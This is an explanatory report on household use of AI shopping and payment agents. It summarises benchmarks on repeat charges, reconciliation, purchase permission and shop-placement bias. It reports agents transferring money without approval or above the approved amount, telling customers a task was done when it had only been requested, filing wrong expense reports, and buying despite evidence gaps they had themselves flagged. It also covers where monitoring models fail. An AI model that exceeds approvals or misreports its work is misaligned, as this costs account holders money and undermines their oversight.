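An agent can obtain the order and the charge by itself, but a person has to report what is missing from the delivery, perhaps by photographing the shopping. The shop's delivery record can't confirm what arrived, because it shows what the shop believes it packed. Refunds need a separate list with amounts and expected dates, because the card statement doesn't show that a refund is missing.

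### How often energy bills are wrong

Official figures measure billing accuracy only indirectly. Ofgem, the energy regulator for Great Britain, reports in its *Domestic billing performance assessment* that suppliers base 81% of household energy bills on actual meter readings when they first issue them, and that the share rises to 89% after reconciliation. Ofgem cites these figures as evidence that most customers receive accurate bills.

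These figures measure how many bills use real readings, not how many are right. An estimate can be close to the true usage, and a bill with a perfect reading can apply the wrong tariff. The figures do show that an agent will often see estimated bills. If 19% of bills start as estimates, a household with monthly bills would get two or three a year on average, although they probably cluster in homes whose meters don't send readings automatically. Stopping for every estimate would be tiresome in those homes. The agent could instead ask for a meter photograph, and involve the account holder only if the photographed reading would change the bill by more than a few dollars.

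Ofgem's *Domestic Billing Project Assessment* (2026) reports that backbilling, where a supplier charges late for energy it failed to bill at the time, makes up around 5% of referrals to the Energy Ombudsman. That is a share of complaints, so it doesn't show how many bills are affected. Ofgem's *Energy Consumer Satisfaction Survey* (2026) found that satisfaction with the accuracy of bills was about the same in January 2026 as in the previous summer. This doesn't show how many bills are wrong either, because a customer who overlooks an overcharge will still report being satisfied.

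These figures don't include groceries. The best way for a household to find out how often its own shop charges the wrong amount is to count the errors for a couple of months.

### Twelve models and sellers who cheat

Checks are useful only if the agent makes them when a seller asks for money. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 12 models and 80 payment tasks. In each task, the agent had to buy data on a small budget, use it to answer a question, and submit an expense report. The sellers were simulated, but the payments were real transfers of a digital currency tied to the dollar. Some sellers asked for more than the listed price, asked for payment twice, or delivered the wrong thing.

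Every model attempted every task once, which makes 960 runs, and 175 of them failed. Chen and colleagues assigned each failure a main cause:

| Main cause | Runs | A household equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Paid twice | 55 | Paying a bill and then its reminder |
| Paid above the listed price | 55 | Paying $5 for an item on the shelf at $4 |
| Wrong final answer | 25 | Telling the household it spent $310 when it spent $350 |
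| Wrong or missing data, or a failed delivery that the agent reported as received | 12 | Ticking off spinach that never came |
| Expired quote or unapproved seller | 10 | Ordering after a discount has ended |
| Wrong expense report | 10 | A budget entry that differs from the charge |
| Did not finish | 8 | A bill left unpaid |

Agents paid repeat charges more often than they accepted inflated prices. When a seller asked for a second payment for data the agent had already bought, the agent paid in 52 of 108 cases (48%). Agents accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the listed price (17%).

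Individual models varied widely around these averages. Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed 36. Claude Opus 5.5 declined all nine repeat charges it met, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. A household that chooses an assistant by brand may therefore not know whether it will pay a repeat charge.

Sonnet 5.5 passed all 27 tasks about buying within a budget but only 7 of the 26 with a dishonest seller, so a month in which the agent never exceeds its grocery limit is weak evidence that it would notice a double charge. Price is also a poor guide to reliability. Including the fees for running the model, GPT-6.1 Sol cost about $0.26 per payment task and made no payment or budget errors, while Claude Fable 5.1 cost $1.97 and made such errors in 5% of tasks.

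In one pair of runs, Opus and Sonnet had each made 12 purchases at $0.001 when a seller asked to be paid again for a company filing. Sonnet paid another $0.001 and failed the test. Opus refused, bought the filing elsewhere for $0.010 and passed, although its run cost $0.022 in total and Sonnet's cost $0.013. A failure therefore shows that an agent paid a charge it didn't owe, but gives little indication of how much money was at stake.

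The test has other limits as a guide to household shopping. The agents bought financial data for fractions of a cent or a few cents, and an agent might behave differently over a $61 grocery order. About a third of the tasks centred on a dishonest seller, a far higher share than shoppers meet at a supermarket. The researchers work for BlockRun, which operates the gateway the agents used, so they have a commercial interest in agents that make payments.

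Each task was run only once, so even the best scores are uncertain. For a model that passed 79 of 80 tasks, the 95% interval runs from 93% to 100%. If that range applied to a household placing three orders a week, the agent would mishandle between zero and about eleven orders a year. The real figure is probably near the lower end, since most orders contain no trap. Simple checks can catch both of the most common failures, and Chen and colleagues recommend comparing receipts and prices before each payment.

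### Duplicates that the agent creates

Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which look very safe in that test, look less safe in work where nobody is trying to cheat them. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) ran four recent models through 50 simulated banking tasks, eight times each. One task was to credit a business customer for two returned payments and collect the processing fees. The agents typically subtracted the fees from the credits, then charged the same fees again separately. Opus did this in 5 of 8 attempts, Sol and Gemini 4 Argon in 7 each, and Grok 4.7 in all 8. In most of these attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short.

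The two results are consistent, because a seller's demand for a second payment is a single event that an agent can look up in its purchase history, while in the banking task each step seems reasonable and the mistake appears only when somebody adds the steps up. The same mistake could happen with the $214 electricity bill if the agent makes a part payment in one step and settles "the bill" in another. A check on the total paid for each invoice number would catch both.

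Some models also failed to follow payment approvals. On nine tasks in which the agent had to wait for permission, Gemini moved money without approval or above the approved amount in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment. Opus did so in 11 of 61. Sol failed to follow approvals in 13 of 63, though five of those payments were slightly below the approved amount. Grok had no such failures in 67. In one attempt, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending and transferred $51,800 anyway, when the approval in force covered only $43,650. An agent that has asked the account holder about the disputed $96.60 could likewise pay it before getting an answer, which is a reason to have payment software outside the model enforce the approval.

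Rupawalla's tasks come from commercial banking and are more complicated than a household's bills. The bank's employees were simulated, and some of the models being tested also did the grading. Eight attempts per task leave wide margins of error. But the double fee is hard to attribute to chance, because it occurred in 27 of 32 attempts across four companies' models.

### Automatic alarms and what they miss

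A bank, a wallet provider or the household's own software could also monitor payments and flag any that look wrong. Two numbers describe how well such a system works. Recall is the share of bad payments it flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate payments it flags by mistake. Either number is easy to improve if the other is allowed to get worse.

Srivastava and Paul (2026), in *Agentic Commerce Bench*, measured both for 20 kinds of fraud and error. They generated artificial purchasing sessions from statistics on real agents that buy web services, and tuned their detectors on honest traffic alone, with the aim of flagging at most 10% of it. On new honest sessions the detectors flagged 6.5%. The results most relevant to a household were uneven:

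| What goes wrong | Share flagged |
|---|---|
| A seller provokes repeated payments | 100% |
| A payment exceeds the agent's limit | 90% |
| The agent splits a large payment into small ones | 53% |
| The seller adds charges in stages | 43% |
| The money goes to a substituted recipient | 6% |
| The seller charges 15% to 70% too much | 3% |
| The seller adds a fee for nothing | 0% |

With about 30 sessions of each kind, these shares could be off by up to 19 percentage points. The gap between 3% and 6% is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is real. Eight of the 20 kinds of session did no better than chance.

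Duplicate payments are easy to detect when each intended purchase has its own reference. Using these references, the detectors flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent accidentally paid twice, usually after a payment seemed to fail. Without them, two $58 orders from the same shop in one week look the same whether the household wanted both or the checkout went through twice. A household should therefore have its agent store the shop's order number with every payment.

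Overcharging is hard to detect because many honest purchases also cost more than quoted. In Srivastava and Paul's data, 14.6% of them exceeded the quote by over 15%, so a dishonest 30% increase doesn't stand out. Catching more overcharges would have meant refusing about a fifth of legitimate purchases. Groceries are easier to check because the shop's checkout fixes a price for each item and the receipt gives the weight. The agent can confirm that it was charged the $9.00 a kilo shown at checkout, without having to guess whether $34.43 is a normal total. Srivastava and Paul also expect overcharges to be easier to detect where a quote is tied to a specific checkout.

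The poor result for substituted recipients is less worrying for household bills, because a list of allowed payees covers the dozen or so suppliers that a household pays. Agents that buy from a changing range of services are much harder to monitor.

Because bad payments are rare, most alarms can be false even when only 6.5% of legitimate payments are flagged. Suppose that 10 payments in 1,000 are bad and the detectors flag 44% of them, their overall rate at this setting. They would catch about four bad payments but also flag 64 of the 990 legitimate ones, so roughly fifteen alarms out of sixteen would be false. A household with 20 payments a month would get a little more than one false alarm a month, which is bearable.

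A human check isn't worthwhile for the agents in the data, because their median payment was $0.007 and a check, at an assumed cost of $1, would cost 143 times as much. Srivastava and Paul find that this objection fades once payments reach about fifty cents, so it doesn't apply to a weekly shop. How carefully people look at alarms after the first dozen is a separate problem.

### Fixed rules or a second model

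The check can be a fixed rule, such as "reject a second payment for the same invoice number", or a second AI model that judges the case. Srivastava and Paul compared the two on four kinds of attack that leave signs in the agent's written reasoning. Their fixed patterns flagged 20% of the attacks with no false alarms, while the AI model flagged 26% but also raised false alarms on 13.3% of honest reasoning. Neither is clearly better, because a looser set of patterns might also reach 26% with some false alarms. The comparison is also limited evidence, since the pool of reasoning texts contained only 51 distinct texts.

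The model gave a suspicion score of 0.95 to a sentence in which an agent planned to split a payment into three to stay below a limit. An established scanner for attacks on AI systems gave the same sentence zero. But the model caught only 5% of cases in which the agent wrote one thing and paid for another, because it saw the agent's reasoning and not the payment. A household service that uses a second model to check the agent should show it the original instruction, the cart and the charge, as well as the agent's explanation.

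A spreadsheet formula is a better tool than a second model for checking arithmetic. It costs nothing to run and, provided that it has the right numbers, catches every sum that doesn't add up. *FinBalance* (Tumpati, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gave six models bundles of business documents, some of which contradicted each other. The models identified the fault in 60% of attempts when an invoice's lines did not add up to its total, and in 68% when two incompatible documents shared a reference number. The six included GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have overtaken, so current rates may well be higher.

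That leaves the second model with questions that no formula can settle, such as whether one yoghurt is a fair replacement for another, or whether a "service adjustment" on a bill corresponds to anything the household bought. A sensible division is to let fixed rules block payments and let the second model only refer them to a person. A mistake by the second model can then interrupt the household but can't release any money. At a false-alarm rate of 13.3%, 20 payments a month would bring two or three interruptions, though that rate may not hold for household payments. Using a different company's model for this check may also help, since Rupawalla points to earlier research in which models favoured their own output.

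### Reconciling from the bank's record

Checks before payment will miss some errors, so the household needs to review the whole month's payments afterwards. It should start from the bank's or card issuer's record because the agent's own report may be wrong, as in the ten failures that Chen and colleagues attributed to expense reports.

The agent may also report something as done when it has only requested it. In one of Rupawalla's tasks, a bank had to release its claim on a truck after the customer repaid a loan. One agent told the customer that the bank had released the claim, when the agent had only asked a colleague to do it. Across the four models, 10 of 32 attempts failed the requirement on reporting this step. A household's agent would make the same mistake if it reported a refund as done after only submitting the claim through the shop's form.

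A monthly reconciliation can take five steps:

1. Get the statement from the bank or card issuer directly, through the app or a connection that can only read.
2. Confirm that the opening balance equals last month's closing balance, and that the month's payments and receipts account for the change.
3. Match every charge to one order or bill, by reference number where there is one and otherwise by amount and date.
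4. List what remains on either side: charges without an order, orders without a charge and refunds that have not arrived.
5. Have a person decide what to do about each item on the list, soon enough to meet the deadline for disputing a charge.

Suppose that the agent reports four grocery orders and the part payment for electricity.

| Item | Agent's report | Card statement |
|---|---|---|
| Groceries, week 1 | $58.00 | $58.00 |
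| Groceries, week 2 | $61.20 | $61.20 and $61.20 |
| Groceries, week 3 | $34.43 | $34.43 |
| Groceries, week 4 | $57.10 | $57.10 |
| Electricity, part payment | $117.40 | $117.40 |
| Subscription after a free trial | None | $9.99 |
| **Total** | **$328.13** | **$399.32** |

The $71.19 difference comes from a checkout that went through twice and a trial that nobody cancelled. The shop still owes a $6.30 refund on the week 3 order, but that order matches perfectly, so only the list of expected refunds shows the missing money.

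The second $61.20 could be harmless, because shops that sell food by weight often reserve an amount on the card before charging the final sum, and both may appear for a few days. Disputing every such pair would annoy the shop and the bank needlessly. The agent should wait until any reservation would have expired and treat the two as a duplicate only if both have become final charges.

Matching line by line also catches errors that leave the total correct. Another of Rupawalla's tasks was to divide $40,000 in cash among three business partners. In 15 of 32 attempts, the agents paid out exactly $40,000 but gave one partner $165 too much and the other two too little. If an agent made the same mistake when splitting a shared flat's electricity bill, the bill would be fully paid but one flatmate would have paid too much.

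Telling an agent simply to make the figures balance would be unwise. Tumpati and colleagues showed three models where their reported balances differed from those implied by their own bookkeeping entries, and gave them one chance to revise. The share of correct balance sheets rose by 30 to 33 percentage points. But the models also became worse at identifying contradictions in the documents, by 13 to 52 points, although the smallest of these drops could be chance. The feedback seems to push a model towards reconciling documents that don't agree. A better instruction is to leave every unexplained item on the list, with its amount, and not to invent a category for it.

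### Keeping a budget over many months

Many people also want the agent to track the budget, including how much went on food, what is left for the month and whether the heating costs more than last year. Sorting transactions into categories is probably the easiest part. Digits, a company that sells accounting software, sees a real possibility that general AI models can sort transactions as well as people do, and argues that its product's value lies in the system around the model. This is a notable concession from a vendor, but not an independent measurement.

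AI models do less well at broader bookkeeping. Accounting Today's *Generalist AI gets a C+ in accounting* reports that another software vendor, DualEntry, tested 19 models on 101 accounting tasks, from sorting transactions to bank reconciliation. The best model scored 77.3%. DualEntry's *Elon Musk's Grok Beat ChatGPT & Claude at Accounting (2026)* reports that no model scored above 85% in a later round. DualEntry sells the kind of controls these results make desirable, and business accounts contain much that household accounts do not.

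Scores were lower on a harder test, *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026), for which accountants wrote 160 month-end tasks about invented companies. On the 61 reconciliation tasks, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met an average of 59.4% of the graders' criteria. Across all 160 tasks, no model answered more than 2.6% fully correctly in all eight attempts, and 93 were never fully solved by any model. The researchers chose tasks on which earlier models did badly, so these rates understate how models do on ordinary bookkeeping. Households also have no accrued expenses or client advances to track. But the inconsistency may carry over, so an agent that gets one month's accounts right may get the next month's wrong.

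One of their examples shows that two records can match even when both are incomplete. The agent had to compare a law firm's list of costs paid for clients with the matching account in its books. Both showed $0.00, and the agent reported that they agreed. But $23,500 of these costs were in a different account, so they were missing from both records. Similarly, if a household's agent compares its own shopping log with a budget app that it also fills in, the two will agree even if a subscription is missing from both.

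Errors can also build up from month to month. The AI company Penrose published AccountingBench in 2025 to test models on long tasks where this can happen. Benchek and colleagues describe the task as closing the books of one real software company, with a human accountant's work for comparison. Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)* reports that the test covered a year of the company's finances and that the models failed. Those models are now well behind the best, and one company is a small sample. Newer tests such as *APEX-Accounting* cover better models and more companies, but each task stops at the end of one month, so they don't show whether today's agents still accumulate errors over a year.

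If the agent overlooks a $9.99 subscription every month and carries its own balance forward, its figure for the money left will be $59.94 too high after six months. It can easily prevent this buildup by starting each month from the bank's closing balance. The error then never exceeds $9.99, and it shows up in the first month as a gap between the agent's balance and the bank's.

Software should also do the adding. Tumpati and colleagues compared the balance sheets that models reported with those calculated from the models' own entries. For four of the six models, the calculated balance sheets were correct more often, by 26 to 41 percentage points. DeepSeek Chat's entries produced the correct balance sheet in 47% of cases, but the model reported the correct one in only 7%. A household can let the agent propose a category for each line of the statement and leave the totals to a spreadsheet.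 A misfiled line then distorts the category totals, but the overall total still matches the bank's.

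## Shopping simulations of when agents buy without asking

Reconciliation shows whether a household paid the right amount for what its agent ordered, but not whether the agent should have asked first. Most of the evidence on when agents should ask comes from simulated shops, where researchers can show an agent the same product many times and change one detail, such as the returns policy. That would be hard to do in a real supermarket.

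### A good match and permission to buy

An agent that knows a family's taste in coffee might find a new blend that suits it perfectly. That is a good reason to recommend the coffee, but whether the agent may also buy it depends on other things, such as whether the shop accepts returns and whether the product page confirms that the coffee is decaffeinated.

Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan (2026), in *Preference Is Not Permission*, treat these as two different quantities. Fit is how well a product suits the person. Permission is the furthest step the agent may take without asking, and they tie it to four further factors:

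- whether the product information settles the shopper's main concern
- whether the shopper can undo the purchase
- how the price compares with the shopper's own ceiling for that kind of product
- whether there is real time pressure

The researchers, who work at a Japanese fashion retailer's laboratory, built their cases from Amazon reviews. They looked for shoppers who repeatedly raised the same concern, such as shoes that pinch, and invented a product for each shopper to buy. In the starting version of every case, all the factors favoured the purchase: the product suited the shopper's taste, the information settled the concern, the shop accepted returns, the price was 60% of the ceiling and there was plenty of stock. The researchers then changed one factor and kept the others fixed, so any change in an agent's behaviour had to come from that factor. A few cases combined two changes. A second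 set covered hotel bookings.

Sixteen models from Google, OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba decided what to do in each case. Fifteen people, each playing the shopper, judged 270 of the same cases by choosing "don't buy", "confirm first" or "buy automatically". For the models, putting the product in the cart counted as buying automatically, but this hardly affects the results because 97% of these actions went on to checkout or purchase.

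The main instructions pushed the models towards buying. Under them, the purchase was delegated, the user did not want to hear from the agent unless necessary, and a recommendation alone would leave the task unfinished. When given a milder request for suggestions, the models made recommendations but did not buy. The results therefore describe agents that have been told to go ahead, as they would be under a standing instruction.

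### What stops an agent from buying

| What the researchers changed | What the models did when told to go ahead |
|---|---|
| Price anywhere from 12% to 90% of the ceiling | Bought in 91% to 99% of cases |
| Price 20% above the ceiling | Bought in 0.4% |
| Missing or conflicting information on the main concern | Declined in about 60% under the most permissive wording |
| No returns | Declined in 17% for clothes and 10% for hotels under the most permissive wording |
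| Poor match to the shopper's taste | Bought in 89% |

The agents almost always refused to spend more than the ceiling, but they did not grow more cautious as prices approached it. With a ceiling of $60, such an agent would be about as ready to spend $54 as $7, and would almost always refuse to spend $72. Even the models that bought most freely stopped at the ceiling. A household that allows $20 for cheese should therefore expect the agent to buy some at $18. Separate ceilings for each kind of product, set a little above the usual price, work better.

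A poor taste match often did not stop the models from buying. Gemini 2.5 and Gemini 3.1 never bought when information on the main concern was missing, but they still bought between 57% and 77% of the products that the case described as a poor match. In these cases, the human judges refused the purchase in 24% of their answers, wanted to confirm it in 47% and allowed it in 29%. For a household, such a purchase could be a yoghurt that nobody likes, which costs little but may be bought again every week.

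The result on missing information is more worrying. Each model also had to report whether the evidence was missing, conflicting or sufficient. In 60% of the purchases on weak evidence, the model had reported the gap and bought anyway. Reading the product page better would not have prevented these purchases, because the models had already identified the problem. They lacked a rule linking that report to the decision to buy.

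The models differed sharply in how often they bought from an unknown seller. When the researchers changed only the seller, to one without ratings, Gemini 3.1 Pro never bought, the two Gemini 2.5 models bought in 23% and 27% of cases, and the least cautious models bought in 93% to 100%. A list of allowed shops removes this difference without relying on the model's judgment.

Two warnings together sometimes stopped a model from buying when neither did alone. Low stock was the exception, because adding "likely to sell out" to a product with missing information made models buy more often, by 12 percentage points on average under the most permissive wording and by 40 for the worst model. People became more careful instead.

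### How much the wording matters

Shimizu and colleagues repeated the test with five standing instructions. The most cautious told the agent to buy only when confident and to ask if it had any doubt. The most permissive began "Just buy the best match and take care of it yourself". When the evidence was weak, the models held back in 100% of clothes cases and 98% of hotel cases under the most cautious instruction, compared with 60% and 59% under the most permissive.

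Models varied widely around the average. GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and the Gemini models held back nearly every time even under the permissive wording, whereas small models such as GPT-5-mini almost never did. Small models are cheaper to run, which gives a shopping service a reason to use one. When the shopper could not return a product, permissive wording made nearly every model less likely to hold back. In the clothing cases, the rate of holding back fell from 92% to 17%.

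These changes came from the meaning of the instruction. Adding "please" or reordering the clauses made little difference, and 24 rewordings of one instruction left the ranking of the models mostly unchanged.

Cautious wording also made the models buy less often when nothing was wrong. They bought in only 34% of these cases under the most cautious instruction, compared with 94% under the neutral one. Shimizu and colleagues count the missing purchases as excess caution. But their human judges allowed automatic purchase in only 41% of such cases, so the most cautious wording came closer to what the judges wanted than the neutral wording.

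### What people were willing to allow

The most useful finding for a household deciding how to start is how the human judges answered in the most favourable cases, where the product was right, returnable and within budget. Of their 63 answers, 26 allowed the agent to buy, 33 required confirmation and 4 rejected the purchase, so 37 opposed automatic purchase. Two of the judges are also authors of the study, but a majority (25 of 45) still opposed it when their answers were excluded.

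People disagreed a great deal, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement varied by factor. When the shop refused returns, two judges gave the same answer 71% of the time, mostly "confirm first". They agreed 39% of the time when only the size of the price changed, and 34% of the time when the product was a poor taste match. With three possible answers, random guessing would produce agreement about 33% of the time.

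Some of this disagreement comes from judges applying their own consistent standards. A simple statistical model fitted to one judge's answers correctly predicted whether that judge would allow automatic purchase in 82% of the remaining cases, compared with 72% for the best single combination of AI model and wording. Always guessing the judge's more common answer would be right in 68% of cases, so the 82% is weaker evidence for learning each user's limits than it first appears. The judges also answered only once, so the study can't show whether they would set the same limits a month later.

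About 30 to 40 answers were often enough for a useful prediction. A household could supply that many by going through one weekly shop line by line, but nearly all the answers would approve routine items such as bread. The agent would learn little about where the limit lies unless it also asked about awkward cases, such as a more expensive brand or a shop with no returns.

### A second model that checks the evidence

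Shimizu and colleagues tested two remedies. The first is a separate, cheaper model that checks every purchase before it goes through. It sees only the shopper's main concern and the product information, and classifies the evidence as sufficient, insufficient or conflicting. Unless the evidence is sufficient, software replaces the purchase with a question to the user.

The researchers applied this check to the decisions they had recorded, and it stopped every purchase on weak evidence across all sixteen models and five wordings. Under the most permissive wording, it produced 181 requests for confirmation, while asking before every purchase would have produced 657. Only 2% of purchases with full evidence triggered a needless question. The shopping model's own reports of gaps would have caught only 60% of the bad purchases, so using a separate model was worthwhile.

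The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. The researchers wrote the product information so that the answer to the concern was either clearly present or clearly missing, and the checker agreed with their labels in 96% of cases. Real product pages are vaguer. A supermarket may write "suitable for most diets", and someone has to decide whether that answers the concern.

An ordinary household grocery order should also trigger fewer questions than the test's 181 in 657, because the test deliberately included many cases with missing information. But the other 476 purchases went through without a question, and the check covers only evidence, so it lets through products that the shop won't take back or that nobody in the family likes. Many of the human judges would have wanted to hear about those.

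### A card with personal rules

The second remedy adds a short list of personal rules, such as "confirm first when non-returnable", to the agent's instructions. The researchers derived each judge's rules from a statistical model fitted to that judge's answers. They then counted how often an agent bought when that judge had not allowed automatic purchase.

The sixteen models made unauthorized purchases in 39% to 87% of cases without the card and in 11% to 48% with it. The rate fell for every model, and GPT-5-mini's dropped from 74% to 20%. Qwen3-Next-80B, which had one of the two highest rates without the card, still made unauthorized purchases in 48% of cases with it.

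The agents bought less partly because they asked more. They asked for confirmation in 32% of cases, up from 4%, while people chose to ask in half of theirs. The agents also missed 36% of the purchases that the judge would have allowed, up from 15%. For groceries, a missed purchase can mean running out of milk, which is annoying but easier to fix than an unwanted order.

This experiment measures whether a model follows the rules it is given. It can't show whether the rules fit new situations, because the researchers derived each card from the same cases they tested it on. The judges also didn't write the cards, and rules that people write themselves may work less well.

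Even the best rate, 11%, is high for a rule a household cares about. Price ceilings and lists of shops belong in payment software, and the card is better used for preferences software can't check, where an occasional slip is tolerable.

### From clothes and hotels to groceries

The study used no real money. The judges were the researchers' own professional and academic contacts, and they imagined being somebody else. People may be stricter or less careful with their own card. Each case was a single decision, whereas a household can correct its agent week after week. The study did not include the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, or any from Anthropic.

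The kind of purchase matters too. People allowed the agent to buy automatically in 50% of the hotel answers but only 25% of the clothing answers. One judge answered all 270 cases. A statistical model trained on that person's hotel answers and tested on their clothing answers, or the reverse, was right about 31% of the time, roughly what guessing would achieve. Within the same kind of purchase, accuracy was 83% to 91%. An agent that has learned when somebody will let it buy shoes without asking should therefore not apply the same limit to food.

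Models might buy groceries without asking more readily than in either case, because most items are cheap and familiar. The percentages are unlikely to carry over, but the pattern is a better guide. The models rarely exceed a stated spending limit, but they often buy when information is missing, and permissive wording widens that gap.

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a phone simulation with some newer models, also found that agents ask too little. It gave seven agents 130 vaguely worded tasks on behalf of one invented person, along with a log of 3,051 of that person's past actions. Some of the missing details were in the log, and the rest were known only to the simulated user, who answered if asked. In a household, for example, the order history shows which milk to buy but not that four guests are coming on Saturday.

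The best agent, Claude Opus 5, carried out 91.6% of the required operations but got everything right for the user in only 47.7% of tasks. It asked for 44% of the details that only the user could supply, while the other six agents asked for between 11% and 26%. Asking more would only partly solve the problem, because between 23% and 40% of the agents' requests were unnecessary. When Ning and colleagues added a separate step for questions, the success rate rose, but so did the share of unnecessary questions.

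### Filling a basket within a budget

The test by Li and colleagues, with its coupons and delivery fees, comes closest to a grocery order. Here is how GPT-5.5, the best performer, compares with a selection of the other ten agents:

| Agent | Kept to the budget, reasoning on | Met every requirement, reasoning on | Met every requirement, reasoning off |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 86.3% | 61.2% | 14.4% |
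| GLM-5.2 | 83.5% | 52.9% | 30.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.3% | 50.2% | 35.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 80.1% | 49.5% | 21.3% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.8% | 44.0% | 14.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.7% | 34.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 63.2% | 5.2% | 12.4% |

The scores are low mainly because small errors add up. Each task had about ten product requirements, and agents failed any given one only around 5% to 7% of the time. But if each of ten requirements fails independently 5% of the time, agents meet all ten in just 60% of tasks. By the same arithmetic, an agent that gets 98% of items right on a 30-item shopping list would make at least one mistake in about 45% of weekly orders, though most of these mistakes would be harmless.

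Requirements that linked several products caused the most failures, followed by quantities. In grocery shopping, examples would be buying sauce without pasta, or three portions for five people.

Agents met budgets less often when the request gave an approximate amount. Across all agents and settings, the total met the budget in 85% of cases when the request gave a maximum and in 87% when it gave a range, but in only 49% when it asked for "around" a certain amount. In 36% of the "around" cases the agent spent too little, because agents tend to treat the figure as a maximum. The researchers based their definition of "around" on the answers of 35 people, which typically ran from 17% below the amount to 13% above it. A weekly shop for "about $120" could therefore cost anything from $100 to $136. Few families will complain about spending less, unless the agent left out something they needed, such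 as washing powder.

Qwen3.6-27B did worse with reasoning switched on. It used the calculator about once per task instead of four times, and made more arithmetic mistakes.

The test leaves out substitutions, the part of grocery shopping that most often requires an agent to ask a question. Its products come from a fixed copy of a shopping catalogue, so nothing sells out between the order and the delivery, and nobody proposes a substitute. Only 15 of the 291 tasks were about restocking household supplies. The takeaway and instant-delivery tasks had a median budget of 31.5 yuan, a little over $4. The researchers work for the Chinese retailer JD.com. Although the orders aren't realistic, the items are, because they come from the copied catalogue.

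### Placement, labels and sales talk

If any of eight toothpastes would do, the way the shop presents them can influence which one the agent picks. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock shop that showed eight products in two rows of four. The product types included toothpaste and toilet paper. They shuffled the positions and assigned labels, prices and ratings at random, then recorded what three models bought.

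A product's position on the page strongly affected whether agents chose it. Claude Sonnet 4 would choose a product in the middle of the top row an estimated five times as often as the same product in the bottom right corner. An "Overall Pick" label from the shop raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model, while a "Sponsored" label lowered it only to about 8% or 9%. Price also had a strong effect, but when the difference was slight, GPT-4.1 missed the cheapest of several otherwise identical products about 9% of the time.

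Sellers can also adapt their product descriptions to the agent. When Allouah and colleagues had an AI model rewrite a toilet paper description, the product's share of Claude Sonnet 4's purchases rose by 15.4 percentage points. Across all products and models, three quarters of such rewrites had no clear effect, but a seller can keep trying until one works.

Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models a choice between two products in more than 80,000 trials, and put the same pairs to 30 people. A higher rating raised a product's chance of selection by 81 percentage points for OpenAI's o4-mini and by 5 for people. The difference was less clear for phrases such as "This product is a best seller!", which shifted people's choices by 10 points and those of eight models by more. The other nine models shifted less, although some of them simply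 favoured the product in a particular position, first or second.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured what such phrases are worth in money. They offered a model two matched products, added a sentence to one, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Six kinds of added text looked equally strong at equal prices, with the model choosing the product that had the text at least 95% of the time. But the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. On a $5 jar of coffee, that would be between 8 cents and $1.07. Rewording the same information also had a large effect. The model would pay more for a product that "9 out of 10 buyers keep" than for one that 1 in 10 buyers returns. The tests used headphones and coffee machines, and no one has shown that the same percentages hold for food.

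Advertising labels may not offer much protection. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested how models choose between software tools. The five models chose the tool with the sales-heavy description 68% to 95% of the time. For DeepSeek-V3, the most easily swayed, a "Sponsored" label changed the result by 3 percentage points and an explicit warning changed it by 1.

Telling the agent what the household values works better than telling it what to ignore. When Cherep and colleagues added that the user distrusts expert recommendations, the effect of endorsements nearly disappeared. Allouah and colleagues found that telling models to ignore position barely helped, whereas telling them to put price first made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. However, an agent can follow a stated preference at the expense of everything else. If it knows only that money is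 tight, it may buy the cheapest toilet paper in the shop, even if the quality is poor.

These biases differ between models and can change with an update, as when Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top. Most of the models in these four studies are also at least a generation old. A household can't keep track of these biases, but it can reduce their effect by naming the brand, or by setting a maximum price per kilo or per roll and letting software make the comparison.

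### Biscuits with no allergen information

Suppose the nut-free biscuits in the earlier example order are for a child with an allergy. The shop offers the $5.10 brand instead of the $4.20 one, the listing has no allergen information, and the person collecting the order wants an answer within a few minutes.

| Factor | The substitute biscuits | Does it favour accepting? |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | Same kind of biscuit, similar size | Yes |
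| Price | 90 cents more, far below any limit | Yes |
| Evidence | Nothing about nuts | No |
| Reversibility | The shop may refund the biscuits, but nobody can undo an allergic reaction | No |
| Urgency | A few minutes to decide | No, though it may push the agent to accept |

Missing evidence about the allergy is enough to rule out the purchase, so the decision shouldn't depend on a count of the rows. But permissive agents went wrong in similar cases, where the product was a good match at an acceptable price and some information was missing. The purchase is also less reversible than the refund makes it seem, because a returns policy covers only the $5.10.

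The agent should first search for the missing information, for example on the manufacturer's page for that exact product. If it finds nothing in time, it should decline the substitute and take the refund, because going without biscuits for a week is a small loss.

"Confirm first" works here only if the agent asks a good question. A parent on a train who gets the message "Similar biscuits available, 90 cents more, accept?" may well tap yes. That approval adds no evidence that the biscuits are safe, since the parent knows even less about them than the agent does. The agent should instead say that the listing has no nut information and that it will decline the biscuits unless somebody can confirm they are safe. If nobody replies, it should decline them.

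The separate evidence check would suit this case, provided a person has written and confirmed an explicit entry that lists the allergy as the household's main concern. If the agent has only inferred from past orders that the family likes oat biscuits, the checker will find plenty of evidence about oats and approve the purchase. A family without allergies can leave this entry out, and its agent can then accept the same biscuits without asking.

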